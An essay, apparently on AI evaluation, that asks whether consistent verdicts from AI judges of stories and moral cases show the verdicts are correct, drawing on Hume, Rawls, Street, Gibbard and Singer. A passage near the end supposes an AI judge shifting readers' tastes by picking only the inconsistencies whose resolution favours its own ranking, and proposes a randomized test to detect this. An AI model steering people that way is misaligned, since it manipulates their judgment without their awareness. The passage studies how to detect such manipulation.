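The genre judge's mistakes, for example, are correlated. Suppose we know that a romance is better than a crime story. If the judge has already ranked several other romances too low, we should expect it to rank this one too low as well.

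A ranking of 100 stories contains 4,950 pairwise comparisons that are all consistent with each other. Any judge with fixed scores produces such a ranking, so this consistency is no evidence that the scores are right, despite the large number of comparisons. Agreement among different AI judges is better evidence, but weaker than it seems, because they share many of the same errors.

Another difficulty is that too many sets of verdicts are consistent. Ten stories have 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties. None of these rankings contains a cycle, but if the stories have a true order, only one is right. Philosophers call the general problem the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it.

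### If value is a matter of fact

What a consistency violation means depends on what makes a verdict about value correct, if anything does. For example, a judge might pick story A over story B in one conversation and B over A in another, even though it could have answered "neither" both times.

Realists hold, as Schwartz and Velasco (2019) put it, that claims about value are true independently of any of our commitments. On this view, a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts has made a mistake, just as a chess engine has when it rates two equivalent positions differently. The minimum error rates calculated from inconsistencies therefore apply, and passing a consistency check raises the probability that the judge is usually right by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

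However, realism does not explain how to find out which judges are usually right. Two realists may agree that one of two stories really is better but have no way to settle which. They can use consistency checks to identify some bad judges, but not to choose between two judges that pass.

### Hume's critics and the key in the wine cask

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume begins by observing that tastes differ widely. People call whatever departs from their own taste barbarous, and soon find others saying the same of them. He still thinks some critics are better than others. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice.

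If the imaginary judge changed its verdict because the stories came in a different order, at least one of its answers depended on something other than the stories. Hume would presumably disqualify that answer, as he would the answer of a critic who envied the author. Passing the consistency check meets only part of his standard, since the genre judge is steady and perceptive but still prejudiced.

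Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. He suggests that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Two AI judges that consistently disagree might be like two readers of different ages, and if so, their disagreement would not show that either is wrong.

To illustrate delicacy of taste, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*, which Lander University's *Readings in the History of Æsthetics* reprints. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen are asked to judge a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

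The key is strong evidence because it is independent of both men's opinions, and because hardly anyone would have guessed leather or iron by chance. It also shows a danger of relying on agreement. Before anyone found the key, the kinsmen seemed to contradict each other about what was wrong with the wine, and a tester comparing their answers might have trusted both less, even though each had detected a different part of the same object.

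But the key confirms only what the men tasted. It doesn't show that the wine was good, as they also said, or that a hint of leather makes wine worse, although most drinkers would agree that it does.

A tester can give an AI judge a similar test by hiding the answer key on purpose. For example, the tester might take a 20-scene story and remove from one scene a detail that the ending depends on. The judge reads only the altered version and says which scene weakens the ending. A judge guessing at random would find the right scene in five such stories in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts. *Tampered ML* ran a similar test with study designs, but its judges saw both versions.

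The test is even better if the judge notices something the tester didn't know. Suppose the judge remarks that one chapter seems to be by a different writer, and the author later admits that a friend wrote it. This would show that the judge responds to real features of the prose, but not whether the friend's chapter was worse.

Moral verdicts often contain factual claims that can be checked in the same way. If a judge opposes a housing plan because rents will rise, that prediction can eventually be compared with actual rents, but the comparison won't settle how much weight to give the tenants' losses against the benefits to other people. Similarly, the genre judge could find every hidden key and still take three points off romances, so hidden keys can show only that a judge notices what is there.

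### If verdicts express attitudes

Expressivists think that "A is better than B" expresses an attitude, such as admiration or a preference, instead of describing a fact. Many of them still call such a verdict true, meaning roughly that they share the attitude. On this view, a judge that calls A both better and worse than B has not necessarily misdescribed anything, so it is less obvious what is wrong with its answers.

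*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) proposes that, roughly, a set of attitudes is coherent if the world could satisfy all of them at once. For example, a magazine with space for one story can't satisfy both a wish that it print A instead of B and a wish that it print B instead of A. On this account, consistency would be a rule for how to value things, and a judge that broke it would be at fault even if there were no fact for it to get wrong.

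Some philosophers doubt that the rule always holds. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. For instance, it seems reasonable to want each of two friends to win the same prize. But a member of the prize jury still has to vote, and an AI judge is usually in the same position, because an editor or a training program will act on its answer.

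Passing a consistency check is also limited evidence of coherence, because most checks look only for incoherence. A judge that ranks stories by the first letter of their titles can pass them. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) reject the common assumption among philosophers that attitudes are coherent as long as they are not incoherent, because it fails to separate attitudes that support one another from a random collection of unrelated ones.

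A tester could check whether the reasons a judge gives predict its verdicts on new cases. If it praises ten stories for their spare prose, it should usually prefer the sparer of two new stories that are otherwise alike. Passing this test is some evidence that the judge has a consistent taste, but not that the taste is good.

It is also unclear whether an AI judge has attitudes to express. If it has none, its verdicts may make more sense as predictions of what a certain group of people would admire. These predictions can be right or wrong, and a tester can check them by asking those people.

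### If there is more than one standard

According to relativists, a verdict is true or false only relative to a standard. A sentimental ending might make a story better by the standards of Victorian readers and worse by those of a modern literary magazine. On this view, the judge that called A both better and worse made an error only if it used the same standard both times. If it switched standards, each answer could be true by the standard it used, but the pair would still not help an editor who needed a single answer.

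As with two judges that disagree, the tester can name the standard in the prompt and see whether the contradiction disappears. If it remains, and the standard doesn't rank the stories equally, the judge has misapplied the standard at least once, which is an error even for a relativist. A judge that passes without being told which standard to use has probably applied one standard consistently. The tester still has to work out whose standard it is and whether the people who will rely on the verdicts share it.

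### Reflective equilibrium

The best case for relying on coherence comes from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a term he introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), according to Cath's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2016). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that people begin with considered judgments, which they have made in circumstances that favour good moral thinking. They look for principles that fit and explain those judgments, then revise the judgments or the principles wherever they conflict. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

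Suppose a hospital committee wants a rule for deciding which patients to treat first:

1. The committee's members agree that wealth should not matter, and that an otherwise healthy 20-year-old should go before an equally ill 90-year-old.
2. They propose a principle that fits both judgments, which is to save as many years of life as possible.
3. They notice that this principle would put a 40-year-old with a disability that shortens life behind an equally ill 40-year-old without one, and most of them find this unfair.
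4. They either amend the principle or accept its verdict, and then look for further conflicts.

Consistency checks can remove verdicts that depend on the order of the patients or on an irrelevant word, since such verdicts hardly count as considered. They can also find conflicts like the one in step 3, but they cannot show whether the committee should give up the principle or its objection to the principle.

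*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the approach partly on the grounds that there is little alternative. People cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so they have to rely on their own judgments. One might say the same about fiction. If considered judgments are the only evidence about which stories are good, there is no better method than making those judgments fit together.

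Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that someone can follow the method faultlessly and still reach unreasonable views if their starting judgments were bad. Suppose the genre judge is biased against romances but rates one of them highly. It then adopts the principle that great fiction never consoles the reader, and marks that romance down because it is consoling. The judge's verdicts are now more coherent, but it has given up the only verdict on a romance that its bias had not affected.

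### The coherent Caligula

This worry is greatest for constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines this as the view that any truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. On some versions, a person has reason to do whatever follows from their values once those values are fully coherent. Coherence would then help make a value judgment correct, as well as being evidence for it.

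The philosopher Allan Gibbard responded by imagining a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts and never contradicts himself. If coherence with his own values is enough, this Caligula has good reason to torture people.

Philosophers influenced by Kant reply that Caligula can't be fully coherent. They argue that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and so must value everyone else's. Critics doubt the last step, because Caligula might value his own humanity and nobody else's without contradicting himself.

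Sharon Street instead accepts the conclusion. She argues that ideally coherent eccentrics are possible and that what they have reason to do depends on what they value. On this view, an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to pursue what he values, though the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. Applied to AI judges, the view implies that coherence doesn't earn deference, because people who don't share a judge's values would have no reason to follow its rankings even if it were perfectly coherent.

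Some eccentrics may also be less coherent than they look. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain but is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he gladly schedules an agonizing operation for a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's treatment of this case. On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his decision. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict. Questioning him on both days would reveal this, but it would not help with Caligula, who wants the same thing every day.

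A defender of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium can answer that it requires more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun argue that enough of the resulting commitments must have some credibility that does not come from coherence, and that the position must balance respect for people's initial judgments against broader goals of inquiry. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) also rejects the charge that the method is just a high-minded form of self-absorption.

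Baumberger and Brun's requirement resembles Lewis's point about witnesses, whose agreement makes a story more believable only if each of them has some credibility to start with. Coherence could add to the credibility of a judge that already ranks clear cases correctly, such as a story above a garbled copy of it. It could add much less to Caligula's, because almost everyone rejects his starting judgments. This explains why his coherence shouldn't impress us, but it doesn't refute him, since he would reject our starting judgments too.

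### Correcting human judgments

Even if people's own judgments are the only starting point, an AI judge that disagrees with them could still be right, because those judgments also conflict with one another. The judge could give people a reason to consider its verdict by pointing out where their judgments conflict.

The philosopher Peter Singer made a well-known argument of this kind in 1972. Most people think a passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it muddies their clothes. Far fewer think they must make a similar sacrifice to save a child in a distant country. Singer argued that there is no morally important difference between the two cases, so people should give much more than they do.

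An AI judge could argue in the same way. Suppose it ranks one patient first and the hospital committee ranks another first. The judge points out that, a month earlier, the committee decided the other way in a case that differed only in the patients' jobs, which the committee says it ignores. Its members can confirm this from their own records without trusting the judge or being able to assess its medical reasoning, so this kind of argument avoids much of the problem with persuasive explanations.

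The inconsistency gives the committee a reason to think again, but it leaves several things unproved:

- **Which judgment was wrong.** The committee could change today's decision or regret last month's. Singer's readers could likewise give more to distant children, or decide that saving the child in the pond is admirable but not required.
- **Whether the cases are really alike.** Some of Singer's critics argue that it matters how near the child is, or how many other people could help. A difference in the patients' jobs might turn out to matter if one of them is a surgeon whom other patients need.
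- **Whether the judge is right.** People can be inconsistent without the judge's verdict being the best way to resolve the conflict. A third patient may have a stronger claim than either of the other two.

The judge's choice of which conflicts to mention also matters. People hold many views that do not quite fit together, so a judge could gradually make a group of readers fonder of romance by mentioning only the conflicts whose resolution favours it. Another judge could make them less fond of it by mentioning different conflicts. In both cases, each step might be fair and the readers might end up more consistent.

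A tester can check whether a judge sways readers by choosing which conflicts to show them. The tester randomly divides the readers into two groups. For one group, the judge picks conflicts in the readers' past verdicts that count in favour of its own ranking. For the other, a second judge of similar ability picks conflicts that count against that ranking. Nobody tells the readers either judge's verdict. If 60% of the first group move towards the ranking and 55% of the second move away from it, the choice of conflicts explains most of the movement, and the result offers little support for the ranking. If 60% of the first group move towards it and only 10% of the second move away, the ranking fits the readers' other judgments better than its opposite does. That gives those readers a good reason to take the ranking seriously, although readers who started with different judgments might resolve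 the conflicts differently.
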